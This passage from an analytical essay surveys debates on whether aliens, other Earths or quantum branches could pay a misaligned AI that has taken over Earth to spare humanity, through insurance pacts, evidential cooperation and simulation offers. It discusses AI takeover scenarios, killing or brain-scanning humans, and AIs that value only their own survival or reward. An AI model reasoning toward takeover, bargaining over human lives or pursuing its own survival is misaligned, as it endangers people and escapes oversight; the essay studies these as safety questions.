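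*Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008) finds a serious problem with the scale-factor rule. Once it accounts for the collapse of matter into galaxies, the rule predicts a cosmological constant up to 5,000 times larger than the real one. Freivogel raises another problem, which applies to every rule that cuts off spacetime. However late the cutoff comes, a fixed fraction of the observers born before it reach it before they die, just as a fixed fraction of everyone ever born into a steadily growing population is alive on doomsday. Taken literally, this means that time might end. The same 0.8 can then be read as a one-in-five chance that the trading partners' world ends within a billion years. A cautious AI might prefer its partners to deliver promptly, but these odds would not ruin the trade.

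No rule is generally accepted. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) notes that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, but Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, still describes the problem of choosing one as unsolved. An AI can assign probabilities to the rules, as it does with other uncertainties. If it gives the clock rule a 10% chance and the others 90%, the payers need to offer about a tenth more.

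### Are the pockets really separate?

Freivogel considers a more radical answer, taken from the study of black holes. Physicists who treated the inside and outside of a black hole as separate parts of one system wrongly concluded that information disappears. Many now think such descriptions are reliable only for the region that a single observer could exchange signals with. In an inflating universe, the infinities all come from counting places that can never be in contact, and Freivogel suggests they may be an illusion of the same kind.

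Nomura's measure builds on this idea. It describes the whole multiverse as a single quantum state, seen by one observer and extending only to that observer's horizon. The different pockets are terms in that state, and the ordinary rule for quantum probabilities determines how much each one counts. Guth and Nomura describe this as a complete unification of the multiverse with many-worlds. The measure problem largely goes away, and p becomes a branch weight again. But pockets would then exist only as branches, so they would be a poor backup for someone who worries that many-worlds is false.

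### What our own early date suggests

Even with an agreed way to count, there is reason to suspect that payers are rare. A civilization that settles its galaxy may contain vastly more people than one that dies young. If many civilizations settled their galaxies, most people would live in large, old civilizations, and we do not. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (*Universal Doomsday*, 2013) call this the universal doomsday argument. They find that it has some force, but that our prospects are better than older versions of the argument implied, at least if civilizations face only a few early threats.

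*Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* adds that, in an infinite universe, the argument applies only to dangers that shorten the average lifetime of all civilizations, not to dangers peculiar to ours. A mathematical obstacle to alignment would threaten all civilizations, so someone who accepts the argument should think it more likely that alignment fails nearly everywhere. In that case, payers have the least to offer for each world that loses. Many philosophers reject the argument's premise that we should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who ever lives.

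## Alien civilizations and whether they fail for the same reasons

Aliens as well as humans could bargain with misaligned AIs for human lives. In a large universe, other species have probably evolved, built computers and faced the same problem of controlling an AI smarter than themselves. Some may have solved it or decided never to build such an AI. Under the proposal, these aliens would devote a small share of their resources to whatever distant misaligned AIs want, and in return the AIs would spare the people who made them.

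*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists compensation from aliens or from acausal trade among the reasons a misaligned AI might keep humans alive. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, had argued about aliens with Soares and others a year earlier, in the comments under Matolcsi's post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. They often use "evolved life" to mean species produced by natural selection, as opposed to the AIs those species build.

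Alien civilizations could help where copies of Earth cannot, because they differ from us in more ways. Whether those differences help depends on why humans would fail.

### Three causes of failure

A student who fails an exam may have had a fever that day, in which case the student's classmates probably passed. The school may have taught the subject badly, in which case students at other schools may have passed. Or a misprint may have made the exam question impossible to answer, in which case everyone failed.

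Humanity could lose control of its AI for similar reasons.

| Cause of failure | Example | Do copies of Earth differ in this? | Do aliens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of computer science | No method can check the goals of an AI cleverer than its makers | No | No |
| Traits of a species and its institutions | Governments ignore warnings | No, if their history matches ours until now | Yes |
| Chance | A key researcher falls ill | Yes | Yes |

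Soares mentions two traits of our civilization that nobody can be sure about yet: how readily people respond to arguments and how sensibly governments act when public opinion shifts. A copy of Earth that has matched ours until today has the same people and governments, so it will succeed where we fail only if it is luckier. An alien species may respond to arguments very differently and may have nothing like our governments.

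Copies that match us only up to some earlier date fall in between. Soares says he has no idea how many quantum events in the 1880s it would have taken to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science and had the right influence on later culture. A copy of Earth where that happened could have much better institutions than ours, but its people would still have human brains. A copy that diverged early enough might therefore avoid a failure caused by our institutions, but only another species could avoid one caused by something all humans share.

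Facts of computer science, such as how hard alignment is, apply to every species, but not every species need fail because of them. One commenter similarly distinguished the physical facts about a civilization's history from the logical facts that determine what sort of AI a civilization with that history would build. The outcome depends on both. Someone who knew Earth's complete physical history but not how hard alignment is could not tell whether humans would keep control.

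### How different aliens might be

Aliens require much less space than duplicate Earths. The smallest simple closed space that the measurements allow would contain about 2 × 10^23 habitable planets, far too few to expect one with the same books as ours. But if one habitable planet in 10^20 produces a civilization that builds AI, a space of that size contains about 2,000 such civilizations, and if one in a hundred of those succeeds, about 20 could be trading partners. Nobody knows the real rate, and it could be low enough that we would be alone in a space of that size. An infinite space like the one the duplicates argument assumes would contain infinitely many aliens even at a far lower rate.

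There are reasons to expect aliens to share some of our weaknesses. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilization, and that we did so because we were the first species able to. If evolution works the same way elsewhere, most species that build computers will start when they are only just clever enough, and they may be about as badly prepared for AI as we are. They would probably also have rival groups, since natural selection favours individuals who compete, and rivalry would give them a reason to rush AI development.

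Even barely capable species could still differ in ways that matter. Individuals who live for a thousand years might worry more about a danger two centuries away. A species that lives underwater, where it is hard to make fire or smelt metal, might have had philosophy and stable government long before it had electronics. These are guesses, since we have only one civilization to study. The trade requires enough aliens to succeed in the cases where we fail, but it doesn't require most of them to be wiser than us.

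### Failures that go together

Greenblatt considers three planets with equal resources. The aliens on each planet think they have a 50% chance of losing control of their AI, and he assumes for simplicity that the planets' fates are independent. All three lose control in one case out of eight. In six of the other seven, some planets keep control and others lose it, so the winners could trade with the AIs on the losing planets to get them to spare their makers.

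If a single unknown fact about computer science instead decides what happens on all three planets, each still has a 50% chance, but they win or lose together. Either they all win and none needs rescuing, or they all lose and none can help. An agreement to help one another, made before anyone knew the fact, would therefore never save anyone.

If a thousand civilizations each have an independent 50% chance of success, close to half will succeed practically every time. If one shared fact decides the outcome for all of them, they succeed or fail together, and a thousand are no better than one. Real civilizations probably fall somewhere between these extremes, so the question is how much one civilization's failure should lead us to expect others to fail.

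As with quantum branches, an estimate of humanity's chances does not show whether alien civilizations fail for the same reasons. Greenblatt understood Soares to put the chance of an AI takeover on Earth at about 85%. If that means that about 15% of civilizations in our position keep control, many would be left to trade with an AI that took over here. If it means that nearly all of them share the same fate, and we don't know which, a takeover here suggests that almost none would be left to trade.

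### What Greenblatt, Soares and Habryka expect

Greenblatt's first guess was that evolved life controls about 50% of all resources, with misaligned AIs holding much of the rest. Even if the true share were one in a thousand, he thought compensating AIs for not killing everyone should take fairly few resources. Later, for the sake of argument, he used a figure he considered conservative. If evolved life holds 1% of resources and spends a millionth of that on rescuing other species, it spends one part in 100 million of all resources, which he thought would "get you a lot".

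Soares was willing to accept that evolved life, most of it not human, takes control of its surroundings about 1% of the time. But if our civilization fails, he doubts that even 1% of the human histories that have branched off in the past 12,000 years succeed. He thinks our failure would be closely tied to the course of recorded history, and that a successful branch would have to split off at least a generation ago and happen, through changes in the weather, to produce an unusually capable population. In another comment he called one surviving branch in a billion a generous guess. By those figures, aliens are at least ten million times as likely as human branches to survive and be able to trade.

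Soares and Greenblatt agree that successful aliens probably exist. They disagree about civilizations that resemble ours in competence but not necessarily in biology. Greenblatt expected Soares to think that failures would be highly correlated among civilizations that look about as competent to him as ours does. But even if our world had fallen to AI, and the facts about alignment were as bad as in the worst tenth of such cases, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of those civilizations had failed too. He argued that the remaining 0.1% "should be easily enough" to rescue the others, as long as the worlds that count for most are not also the most likely to fail. Greenblatt's own view was much more hopeful. He put the chance of takeover here at about 35%, and guessed that 30% of civilizations in a similar position would keep control even in the worst tenth of cases, though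 he said he hadn't thought about this very carefully.

Soares replied that there was "a decent chance" that the failures were "hypercorrelated". He gave the example of a problem that dath ilan could solve and Earth could not come close to solving. Dath ilan is a fictional world whose people reason and cooperate much better than we do. If alignment is like that, civilizations as badly prepared as ours would do little better together than human branches would do alone, because none of them could rescue the others.

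This objection applies to the 0.1% but not the 1%, because dath ilan would count as evolved life. If a few civilizations are that competent, they can make the trade even if every civilization resembling Earth has failed. But they would have to want to help species much less competent than themselves, and Soares doubts this most. He thinks aliens would rather spend their resources on creatures closer to them. Greenblatt told Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, it was plausible that more competent aliens would save some humans even if aliens similar to us always failed, but he called this "even less good to depend on". Habryka disagreed that competent aliens would save us, though he said he had not thought very hard about it.

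Greenblatt's two shares lead to different amounts of rescue spending because he pairs them with different levels of generosity. The 1% share applies to all evolved life, which he assumes spends a millionth of its resources on rescue. The 0.1% share applies to civilizations about as competent as ours. In a related example, he imagines such civilizations agreeing in advance to spend at least a thousandth of their resources on saving one another. If one in a thousand of them succeeds and spends a thousandth, the total is one part in a million, 100 times the amount from the wider group.

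### Three hypotheses about alignment

An example with invented numbers shows where aliens help. Suppose that, before anyone builds a powerful AI, three hypotheses are equally likely:

- **Alignment is easy.** Nine civilizations in ten keep control of their AI, and civilizations like ours do as well as any.
- **Alignment is hard for clumsy civilizations.** One civilization in a hundred is careful enough to keep control. Those like ours succeed one time in a trillion.
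- **Alignment is hard for everyone.** One civilization in a trillion keeps control, whatever its species is like.

Suppose also that every civilization ends up with about the same resources, whether its people or its AI controls them, and that each payer spends a millionth of its resources. By the payment condition, payers can then make up for a loss of up to p × f / (1 − p), where p is the success share and f is the fraction each payer spends, here one millionth.

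| Hypothesis | Largest cost that civilizations like ours could cover | Largest cost that all civilizations together could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Hard for clumsy civilizations | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 99 million |
| Hard for everyone | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10^18 |

Aliens matter mainly if alignment is hard for clumsy civilizations but feasible for more competent ones, in which case they raise the payment by a factor of about ten billion. If alignment is easy, copies of Earth or other branches could pay without them. If it is hard for everyone, aliens would fail as we do, except for those who saw the danger and never built powerful AI. If one civilization in a million does that and still settles a comparable part of space, the success share is a million times higher than one in a trillion. Payers could then cover a cost of one part in a trillion, though without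 powerful AI of their own they might struggle to predict what distant AIs would do.

### Why the average misleads

An AI that has taken over the Earth can treat the takeover as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Takeovers happen on one Earth in ten if alignment is easy and on nearly every Earth otherwise. The AI should therefore lower its probability that alignment is easy from 33% to about 5%, and give the other two hypotheses about 48% each.

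Averaged over those odds, the payment is about one part in 2.3 million, more than 40 times Matolcsi's ceiling of one part in 100 million for a year's delay. Sparing humans therefore appears worthwhile on average, although about 99% of that average comes from the easy hypothesis, which the AI now thinks is probably false.

Suppose the AI finds out which hypothesis is true before it decides. If alignment is easy, it spares everyone and makes a large profit. If alignment is hard only for clumsy civilizations, the payment is one part in 99 million against a cost of one part in 100 million, so the AI is barely better off. If alignment is hard for everyone, the payment could buy a star system about 40,000 times over, but it would make up for only about a sixth of a second's delay, even if the AI had no alien rivals. The chance that payment saves people is therefore about 52% if the payment is just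 large enough in the middle case, but only about 5% if it falls slightly short there.

The AI could act on the average across the hypotheses if it committed itself before learning which one was true. This may be hard, because the bargain requires it to rewrite its own code so that it and its successors never harm people. As Matolcsi notes in his post, doing this reliably amounts to solving alignment, so an AI that manages it will have learned a good deal about how hard the problem is. It still would not know how many alien species were careful enough to solve it, which is the difference between the two harder hypotheses. An AI can learn from events on Earth that humans failed to solve alignment, but it can learn much less from them about other civilizations.

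An AI too early in its development to know how hard alignment is may also be unable to predict what aliens would do. Greenblatt points out that the AI has to give up the most for humans during and immediately after the takeover, when it may not yet be good at such predictions. If the aliens know that its early choices do not depend on theirs, there is no trade at that stage. He thinks clear, binding promises might solve this, but that humanity's promise would not be enough without similar ones from aliens or other branches.

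One commenter suggested that the parties to the trade would take account of a civilization's physical history up to about the present, but deliberately ignore some of the logical facts that decide whether it was doomed. The average would then be the right figure. Soares doubts that competent aliens would agree to this, because it would mean ignoring evidence of their own competence.

### How thin the margin is

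The table compares Greenblatt's two payments with what the AI might lose by sparing people. It leaves out the correction for the share of civilizations that succeed, which changes each entry by about 1% or less.

| What the AI gives up | Payment of 1 in 100 million (1% of resources, a millionth spent) | Payment of 1 in a million (0.1% succeed, a thousandth spent) |
|---|---|---|
| One star system | 400 trillion times the cost | 40 quadrillion times |
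| One year's delay, cosmic expansion only | 50 times | 5,000 times |
| One year's delay with rival aliens, Matolcsi's ceiling | Equal to the cost | 100 times |
| The same, counting volume rather than distance | A third of the cost | 33 times |
| One percentage point off the AI's chance of victory | A millionth of the cost | A ten-thousandth |

The offer of one part in 100 million also falls within Greenblatt's own estimate of what would be needed. He thought that persuading an AI not to kill people after it had nearly complete control would take between a billionth and a ten-millionth of all resources. He thought it would take much more to change how the AI behaves during the takeover, or to get people spared while several AIs compete and every delay is dangerous. An AI that simply prefers having things sooner would also want more in return for waiting.

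Habryka thinks the AI's loss would be far larger than any of these figures. He thinks an AI that cannot turn the Earth into the best possible base for settling space would lose a "non-trivial fraction" of the future. He also worries that during a year's delay someone could build a hostile rival or an asteroid could hit. He thinks the AI might instead quickly scan people's brains and revive them a few years later. If the total loss were even one part in a thousand, an offer of one part in a million would be far too small to make up for it. Matolcsi replied that he would be surprised if keeping humanity alive delayed the AI by more than a year.

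By contrast, aliens could easily compensate an AI for leaving the Earth its sunlight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares leads, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI enclosing the Sun to collect its energy would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of it by leaving a gap for the Earth. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, and expects him to refuse. If aliens offered one part in 100 million of the same fortune, the man would get about $1,700 for his $77. These figures assume an AI that never leaves the solar system. The Earth's sunlight would matter even less to one that did.

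With a payment of one part in 100 million, the bargain works if the AI can wait a year without losing space to rivals, and is doubtful if it can't. That estimate is 1%, on which Greenblatt and Soares agree, multiplied by one millionth, which is Greenblatt's guess about how much aliens would give to save strangers. If aliens gave a tenth as much, the payment would be one part in a billion, too little to make up for more than about five years' delay even with no rivals.

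## Why successful aliens would pay for strangers

A civilization that has kept control of its own AI is safe from anything an AI does on a distant Earth. Greenblatt guesses that aliens in this position would spend a millionth of their resources on rescuing other species. Whether that is realistic depends on their motives. The people who debated Matolcsi's proposal suggested that aliens might help out of charity, as members of a mutual insurance scheme, or because they treat their own choices as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will choose.

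### Dead relatives and living strangers

The rescuers closest to us would care most, but nearly all of them are dead too. Distant aliens succeed more often, but Soares says they have "rather a lot of fools to pay for". Rescuers in between, such as humans whose history split from ours centuries ago, face both problems to a lesser degree.

The table uses Soares's guesses about who succeeds. The last column shows how much each winner would have to give up to make up for a year's delay in every failed world of the same kind, using Matolcsi's upper limit of one part in 100 million for the loss from that delay.

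| Possible rescuers | Share that succeed | Failed worlds per winner | What each winner would have to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, in last-minute branches | Less than 1 in 2^75 | More than 3.7 × 10^22 | Over 370 trillion times what it owns |
| Humans whose history split from ours in the past 12,000 years | At most 1 in a billion | At least a billion | At least ten times what it owns |
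| All evolved life | 1 in 100 | 99 | A millionth of what it owns |

Matolcsi replied that a wider group contains more winners as well as more losers, and that how much each winner has to give up depends only on the ratio between them, not on the number of failed worlds. On Soares's figures, the ratio improves greatly as the group widens. But the winners' motive gets weaker, as it does with loosely matched copies of Earth.

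### Charity

A small gift would be enough. Many people give strangers far more than a millionth of their income, which is five cents on $50,000. To give even this much, aliens must care whether strangers live and must be rich enough that the last millionth of their wealth matters little to them. Soares allows in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that such aliens may exist, and that they might build many paperclips in return for a few species being spared. He also warns that aliens may not be kind at all.

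His other objection, that kind aliens far away would have too many things to spend on besides humans, is weaker than it looks. If aliens gave 1% of their resources to good causes and split that equally among 10,000 causes, one of them rescuing doomed species, a millionth of their resources would still go to rescues. They would not need to favor humans, because at a 1% success rate a millionth is enough to cover every failed world, including ours.

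A form of rescue that takes fewer resources may be a more serious competitor. One commenter on Matolcsi's proposal suggested that successful civilizations could simulate many possible worlds, find people who are about to be killed, and take them out of the simulation to live in comfort. Soares similarly asks why aliens would deal with a hostile AI when they could recreate some civilization that had died. Aliens who believe that a perfect copy of a person is that person could do this at home without trading with anyone. Only aliens who mind the deaths themselves, or who doubt that a copy is enough, have a reason to offer the AI something in exchange for sparing the original people.

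Aliens might also help only those who resemble them. Greenblatt first said that evolved life would rescue other species out of ordinary altruism or for the sake of its own survival. Soares saw no decision-theoretic reason to save "particularly foolish and doomed aliens". Greenblatt partly conceded, agreeing that the case for paying for one's own kind is clearer. He then offered an argument for paying for strangers that doesn't depend on kindness.

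### Insurance before anyone knows the outcome

Greenblatt's argument runs as follows.

1. Early in its history, a civilization cannot tell whether it is competent enough to keep control of a powerful AI. Its people care a great deal about not being killed.
2. Many alien civilizations are in the same position and want the same thing.
3. They would all gain from a rule that whoever turns out to be competent spends, say, a thousandth of its resources on rescuing those who turn out not to be. The rule covers only civilizations that would have paid if they had won.
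4. The winners follow the rule even though they now know that they will never need rescuing, because it looked best before they knew.

The civilizations don't need a signed agreement, because each one works out what the others would agree to and acts accordingly. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post had already suggested calling such an arrangement the "mutual insurance pact of evolved minds".

Greenblatt imagines planets that each put their risk of AI takeover at 50%. By thinking a little longer, each could learn that its real risk is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Under a pact in which the planets that avoid takeover give up a thousandth of their resources to save the others, almost everyone would live. Each planet would face an even chance of that loss instead of an even chance of dying. But if the planets learn their real risk first, the safe ones have no selfish reason to join and the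 doomed ones have almost nothing to offer. The pact works only if the planets decide before learning their real risk, or decide as though they had not learned it.

Greenblatt adds that a civilization that puts its risk at 80% or 90% should still want to join, though it would have to pay more than safer members. In the next table, a fair premium is the amount each winner must give for the winners in its risk class to cover that class's losers. The table again assumes that sparing a world costs one part in 100 million.

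| Chance of failure when joining | Fair premium if you win |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 part in 100 million |
| 85% | 1 part in 18 million |
| 99.9% | 1 part in 100,000 |
| All but one in a trillion | 10,000 times everything you own |

Even a civilization that expects to fail 999 times in 1,000 could easily cover its premium. So the dispute is about which probability the pool should use for humans. If it uses the 15% chance of success that Greenblatt understood Soares to give us, we are a risky but acceptable customer. If it uses the share of worlds like ours that actually succeed, and that share is one in a trillion, nobody should insure us.

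### The smoker and the digit of pi

Soares thinks the pool would use the actual share. He compares the situation to a lifelong smoker trying to join a cancer insurance pool when he already has a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. Nobody would let him in. If he protests that the others would have wanted a pool before they checked their own throats for tumours, they can answer that they don't smoke. Smoking stands for a civilization's incompetence, and the tumour for its approaching death by AI. People may still give the man money for his treatment, but they would be giving it as charity.

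Greenblatt replied that the man would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he started smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people who each have one chance in ten of growing up to own a galaxy. Many ten-year-olds there would agree to give up a millionth of any galaxy they came to own in return for excellent health care if they stayed poor, and the pool would make a good profit. Greenblatt blames the lack of such general insurance in real life on irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection, in which people who know they are bad risks are the keenest to join.

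But the ten-year-old doesn't yet know whether he will smoke, while aliens who can study our history may already know the outcome. For this reason, Greenblatt uses a version of the coin-toss problem that replaces the coin with a digit of pi. He thinks you should pay even though you could have looked up the digit. By the same reasoning, a civilization that could work out its own competence should honour the pact it would have wanted before it worked that out.

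Soares agrees with part of this. He describes such an offer as a payment for making a decision that doesn't depend on some fact, and says you should accept if the payment is worth more to you than using the fact. You lose nothing by taking $100 to choose a restaurant without considering a distant digit of pi, but you should refuse $100 to choose a surgeon without using anything you know about medicine. Soares thinks a civilization's competence is like the medical knowledge, because it is closely tied to the ability to reason at all. He compares the pact to a contract that becomes void if you think about it too hard, and he expects competent aliens to suspect that somebody is trying to cheat them.

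Another commenter answered that the decision to pay would be made by the mature AI that a successful civilization had built, not by today's civilizations. That AI's ability to reason doesn't depend on how competent its makers were, so it could leave out the facts about how hard alignment is without thinking any less clearly. This removes Soares's worry that the payer has to be stupid. But the AI must also believe that it should decide as if it didn't know something it has already learned, and the doubt raised earlier with the digit of pi still applies to that.

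Greenblatt also denied that humans would be tricking better-prepared aliens into paying for them. He has in mind a pool of civilizations that look about as competent as ours, each with a real chance of ending up as a payer.

### How much insurance would buy

Soares estimated the pact's value if it went ahead. Suppose one member in a thousand wins, each winner spends a millionth of its resources on the AIs that killed other members, and those AIs demand a thousandfold markup for distance, transaction costs and better offers from elsewhere. A misaligned AI would then spend about one trillionth of its universe on its makers.

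A trillionth is about 40 billion times the loss from giving up one star system. But it would compensate the AI for less than two days' delay if the only loss came from cosmic expansion, and for about 53 minutes at Matolcsi's ceiling. The markup accounts for most of the difference from Greenblatt's figures, and Soares gave no particular reason for a factor of a thousand.

Soares also thinks aliens could find better insurance. A competent civilization might contain a few rogues with a small chance of launching an AI too early. To protect its own people, it could study what that AI would probably want and bargain with it directly. Soares expects opportunities like this to use up the insurance budget before anyone thinks of us, and charity to far exceed whatever remains.

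Greenblatt agreed that kindness is more likely to save humans than insurance is. His "wild guess" was that the insurance had a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of AI risk and 20% on Soares's. The commenter who proposed mature AIs as payers gave about a 30% chance that some insurance trade would substantially save humanity if nothing cheaper did. These guesses aren't based on data, but they show that even the scheme's defenders would not rely on it.

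### Helping as evidence that others help

Suppose you and your identical twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you can keep $10 or give it up so that the other receives $30. If you think so alike that you almost always make the same choice, you will probably leave with $30 if you give up the $10 and with $10 if you keep it. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news about the world, so you should give up the $10. Your choice is evidence of what your twin does, but it doesn't cause it.

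In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld applied this idea to a large universe, where many minds reason as we do but may have different values. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account, and everyone can gain. He argued that to gain the most, everyone should pursue the same weighted mixture of everyone's goals. This proposal is usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In 2023 Johannes Treutlein turned it into a formal bargaining model and examined how the gains shrink as each party becomes less sure that the others exist.

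Let C be how much you lose by helping, B how much you would gain if everyone similar to you helped, and r how much your own helping raises your estimate of the share of them who do. Helping is worthwhile when

r × B > C.

If B is a hundred times C, your choice only needs to shift your estimate by more than one percentage point. Aliens would be moved by this reasoning only if they believed that such evidence is a reason to act, that many minds elsewhere think as they do, and that something they care about happens in places they can never reach.

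Unlike insurance, evidential cooperation doesn't require winners to act as if they didn't know they had won. But it must benefit them, and people who have already lost control of their world have nothing to give. Only the humans who succeed elsewhere could repay the aliens. On Soares's figures, there is one such success for every billion failures, so the successful humans could offer at most a billionth of their resources for each failed Earth, even if they gave away everything. At Matolcsi's ceiling, that would pay for about five weeks' delay. This calculation does not appear in the literature on evidential cooperation, and humans might do better if they could make something that aliens value highly using few resources. But cooperation between winners does not by itself make human winners more common.

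Soares gives a similar warning about one-sided generosity. An agent with a good decision theory does not cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will never change its behaviour. The exception is when most other players reward kindness to rocks, but he doubts that the universe is full of such players.

Matolcsi and Soares also disagree about how much our own choices tell us about those of aliens. Matolcsi thinks that if we would decide to pay, this is some evidence that others would too, so our decision deserves part of the credit for saving us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman pull a woman from a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Soares thinks the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for very different aliens, but not for genetic copies of people now alive,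 whose decisions he thinks are fairly closely linked to ours. If he is right, both this evidence and affection weaken as beings become less alike. Lukas Finnveden asked in 2023 essays whether human choices resemble those of AIs closely enough to be evidence about them.

### Promises made today

Such a pact seems to require a promise, and Matolcsi wanted people to make one. Dai, who doubts that anyone can bind their future self, described such a promise as one agent yelling at another to do something the other doesn't want to do. Another commenter said he knew adults who had kept promises to their younger selves, though he agreed this was unusual. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, advised against promising specific actions, and Matolcsi accepted this advice. Shlegeris would have people promise only to think carefully about the argument once they were safe. Matolcsi feared that this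 would be too weak, because once he was safe he might think carefully and conclude that the planets had better uses.

Greenblatt thinks promises are mostly unnecessary. Soares takes a similar view of decision theory in general and illustrates it with an old puzzle. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once there. Soares says he would pay at the cash machine without having promised anything, because when he imagines refusing, he imagines dying in the desert. Anthony DiGiovanni, another participant in the discussion, replied that he cares only about the real world. Once at the cash machine, he would be better off keeping his money, and he sees no independent reason to act as his earlier self would have wished.

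People who would pay the driver may still reject the insurance pact. The traveller at the cash machine really was rescued, but a civilization that has won never needed help. It has to give up resources in return for a rescue that would have happened only if things had gone differently, as in the coin-toss problem.

### Other buyers and unwelcome gifts

Even generous aliens might be outbid. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* concedes that an AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many goals, that it stops trying to please any of them. Soares asks why an AI should expect a reward for sparing people rather than for filling space with corkscrews. One commenter imagined that, from the Triassic onwards, relatives of the crocodile had a 20% chance of producing an AI that shared their values, while humans did so in 0.01% of worlds. The crocodile relatives'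 descendants would then hold about 2,000 times as much as ours and could offer more for anything they wanted.

Most such buyers would not compete for the Earth itself. An AI can make corkscrews for a buyer from some other planet and still leave people alone. Matolcsi expects few other buyers to want to protect anything on Earth, so he thinks humans would be hard to outbid for it. The dangerous rival is a buyer with a special interest in humans. Greenblatt mentions aliens who might spend a large part of their wealth to perform rituals on the original people, though he thinks this unlikely. He adds that if the aliens wanted copies of human minds, everyone could have some, because copying takes almost no resources.

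The friendly aliens might also give humans something they don't want. Soares suspects that aliens who wanted to be kind might give every human complete freedom and a budget of wishes, "in a way that many humans fail to survive". In his 2022 post, he imagines a simulated world where people instantly get whatever they wish for and most soon go mad. Aliens trying to help efficiently might let the AI kill everyone, provided that it scanned their brains first. Greenblatt thinks that running the scans later would take far less than one part in 10^25 of the universe. That is at least 100 quadrillion times less than a year's delay would take, so aliens who see little difference between a person and a scan would choose the scans, though most humans would not. The aliens have to know what the people they rescue would want.

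### If humans were the ones to succeed

Habryka objects that trade across worlds multiplies the value of success but doesn't create any success. Successful humans can spend part of what they control on saving people elsewhere, but he thinks no argument from decision theory gives humanity a larger share of the total. He concludes that people should work for success here exactly as they would have done anyway. His objection fits insurance well, since humans have to give up resources in some worlds for what they receive in others. It fits charity less well, because kind aliens who helped everyone could save humans even if humans never succeeded anywhere, though the aliens would still have to succeed first.

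Under the insurance pact, successful humans would have to give up resources to save strangers, as they hoped strangers would do for them. Suppose again that they controlled 10^22 usable planets, divided equally among eight billion people. Greenblatt's thousandth would take 10^19 planets, the shares of eight million people. A millionth would take the shares of 8,000. Most of those planets would be used for the goals of AIs that had overthrown species we know nothing about. In return, the AIs would spare the lives of creatures whom some humans might dislike.

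Greenblatt thinks that rescuing aliens who would have rescued us is normal by everyday moral standards. But he doesn't urge people to do it, and says he doesn't know whether it would be worth the resources.

Some of the AIs would want things that humans would refuse to provide. Matolcsi considers an AI whose great joy is hunting foxes. He would offer it 30 planets instead of ten if it agreed to hunt robot foxes that cannot feel anything. He accepts that no bargain will be possible with some AIs, and the pact would not help the people at their mercy.

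## Whether payments in unreachable places count for the AI

Compensation from duplicate Earths, distant pocket universes or generous aliens would consist of paperclips made somewhere the misaligned AI can never visit or see. Some AIs would value those paperclips as much as their own, and others not at all.

### Four kinds of AI

The standard paperclip maximizer wants as many paperclips as possible, regardless of where they are. If it also reasons in a roughly updateless way, the payment condition applies to it directly. If it gives both branches the same weight, ten planets of paperclips in another branch are worth as much to it as ten planets of paperclips in its own galaxy.

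Now suppose that the AI wants only paperclips it can reach. Training could easily produce this goal instead, because an AI can reach every paperclip it deals with in training. Distant payments are worthless to this AI, however large they are.

Matolcsi's simulations could still persuade the AI. If its world is a simulation, the people running it can let the AI out and give it ten real planets, which it can then reach. If the trade offers ten planets for one, the AI should accept if it thinks the chance of this is above one in eleven. This doesn't apply to an AI that cares only about the world it started in.

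A third kind of AI wants only to keep its reward high or to go on existing. Soares expects an AI that cares only about its own sensory observations to use the whole universe to keep its reward at the maximum for as long as possible. Such an AI does not value distant paperclips. Distant winners could run a copy of it and look after the copy, but this pays the AI only if it regards the copy as itself.

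Here too, Matolcsi relies on simulations. He would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human goals and protected its predecessor. If it merely left people alone, he would give it a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed people needlessly, at most 25%. Suppose that sparing people lowers the AI's chance of surviving in the real world by 0.1 percentage points but raises it by 25 points if its world is a simulation. The AI should then spare people if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above about one in 250. Handing over power is riskier, because the new AI might break its promise to protect the old one. If the chance of that is 10%, the AI should hand over power only if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above one in six.

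Soares would call it a threat to run many copies of an AI and give no reward to any copy that betrays its makers, and he expects the AI to ignore such a threat. Matolcsi gives even an uncooperative AI some chance of survival, partly so that it gains from being created and his own offer is not a threat. But many copies with a 25% chance of survival each are a gain only for an AI that cares about the total across its copies, and a loss for one that cares about the average.

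The fourth AI considers only what its actions cause, an approach usually called causal decision theory. It may want paperclips everywhere, but sparing people on Earth does not cause anyone beyond its reach to make any. *Acausal trade* describes such an AI as treating its own way of thinking as uncaused, so the AI does not take its choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will do. It would still accept Matolcsi's simulation offer, because if it is in a simulation, sparing people does cause the payment.

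| What the AI is like | Payment in a place it can never reach | Payment if its world turns out to be a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wants paperclips anywhere, and reasons updatelessly | Accepts if the payment is large enough | Accepts if the payment is large enough |
| Wants paperclips within its reach | Refuses | Accepts, unless only its original world matters to it |
| Wants reward or survival | Refuses, unless a copy counts as itself | May accept if the offer is survival |
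| Considers only what it causes | Refuses | Accepts if a simulation seems likely enough |

Nobody knows which of these a real AI would resemble. Soares says we do not know how to train an AI to pursue much beyond simple sensory observations, but that this does not mean it will pursue those. He expects it to pursue various things that correlated with reward in training. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will consider only the effects of its own actions, because he thinks many humans do. Another commenter disagrees, pointing to how people naturally respond to threats.

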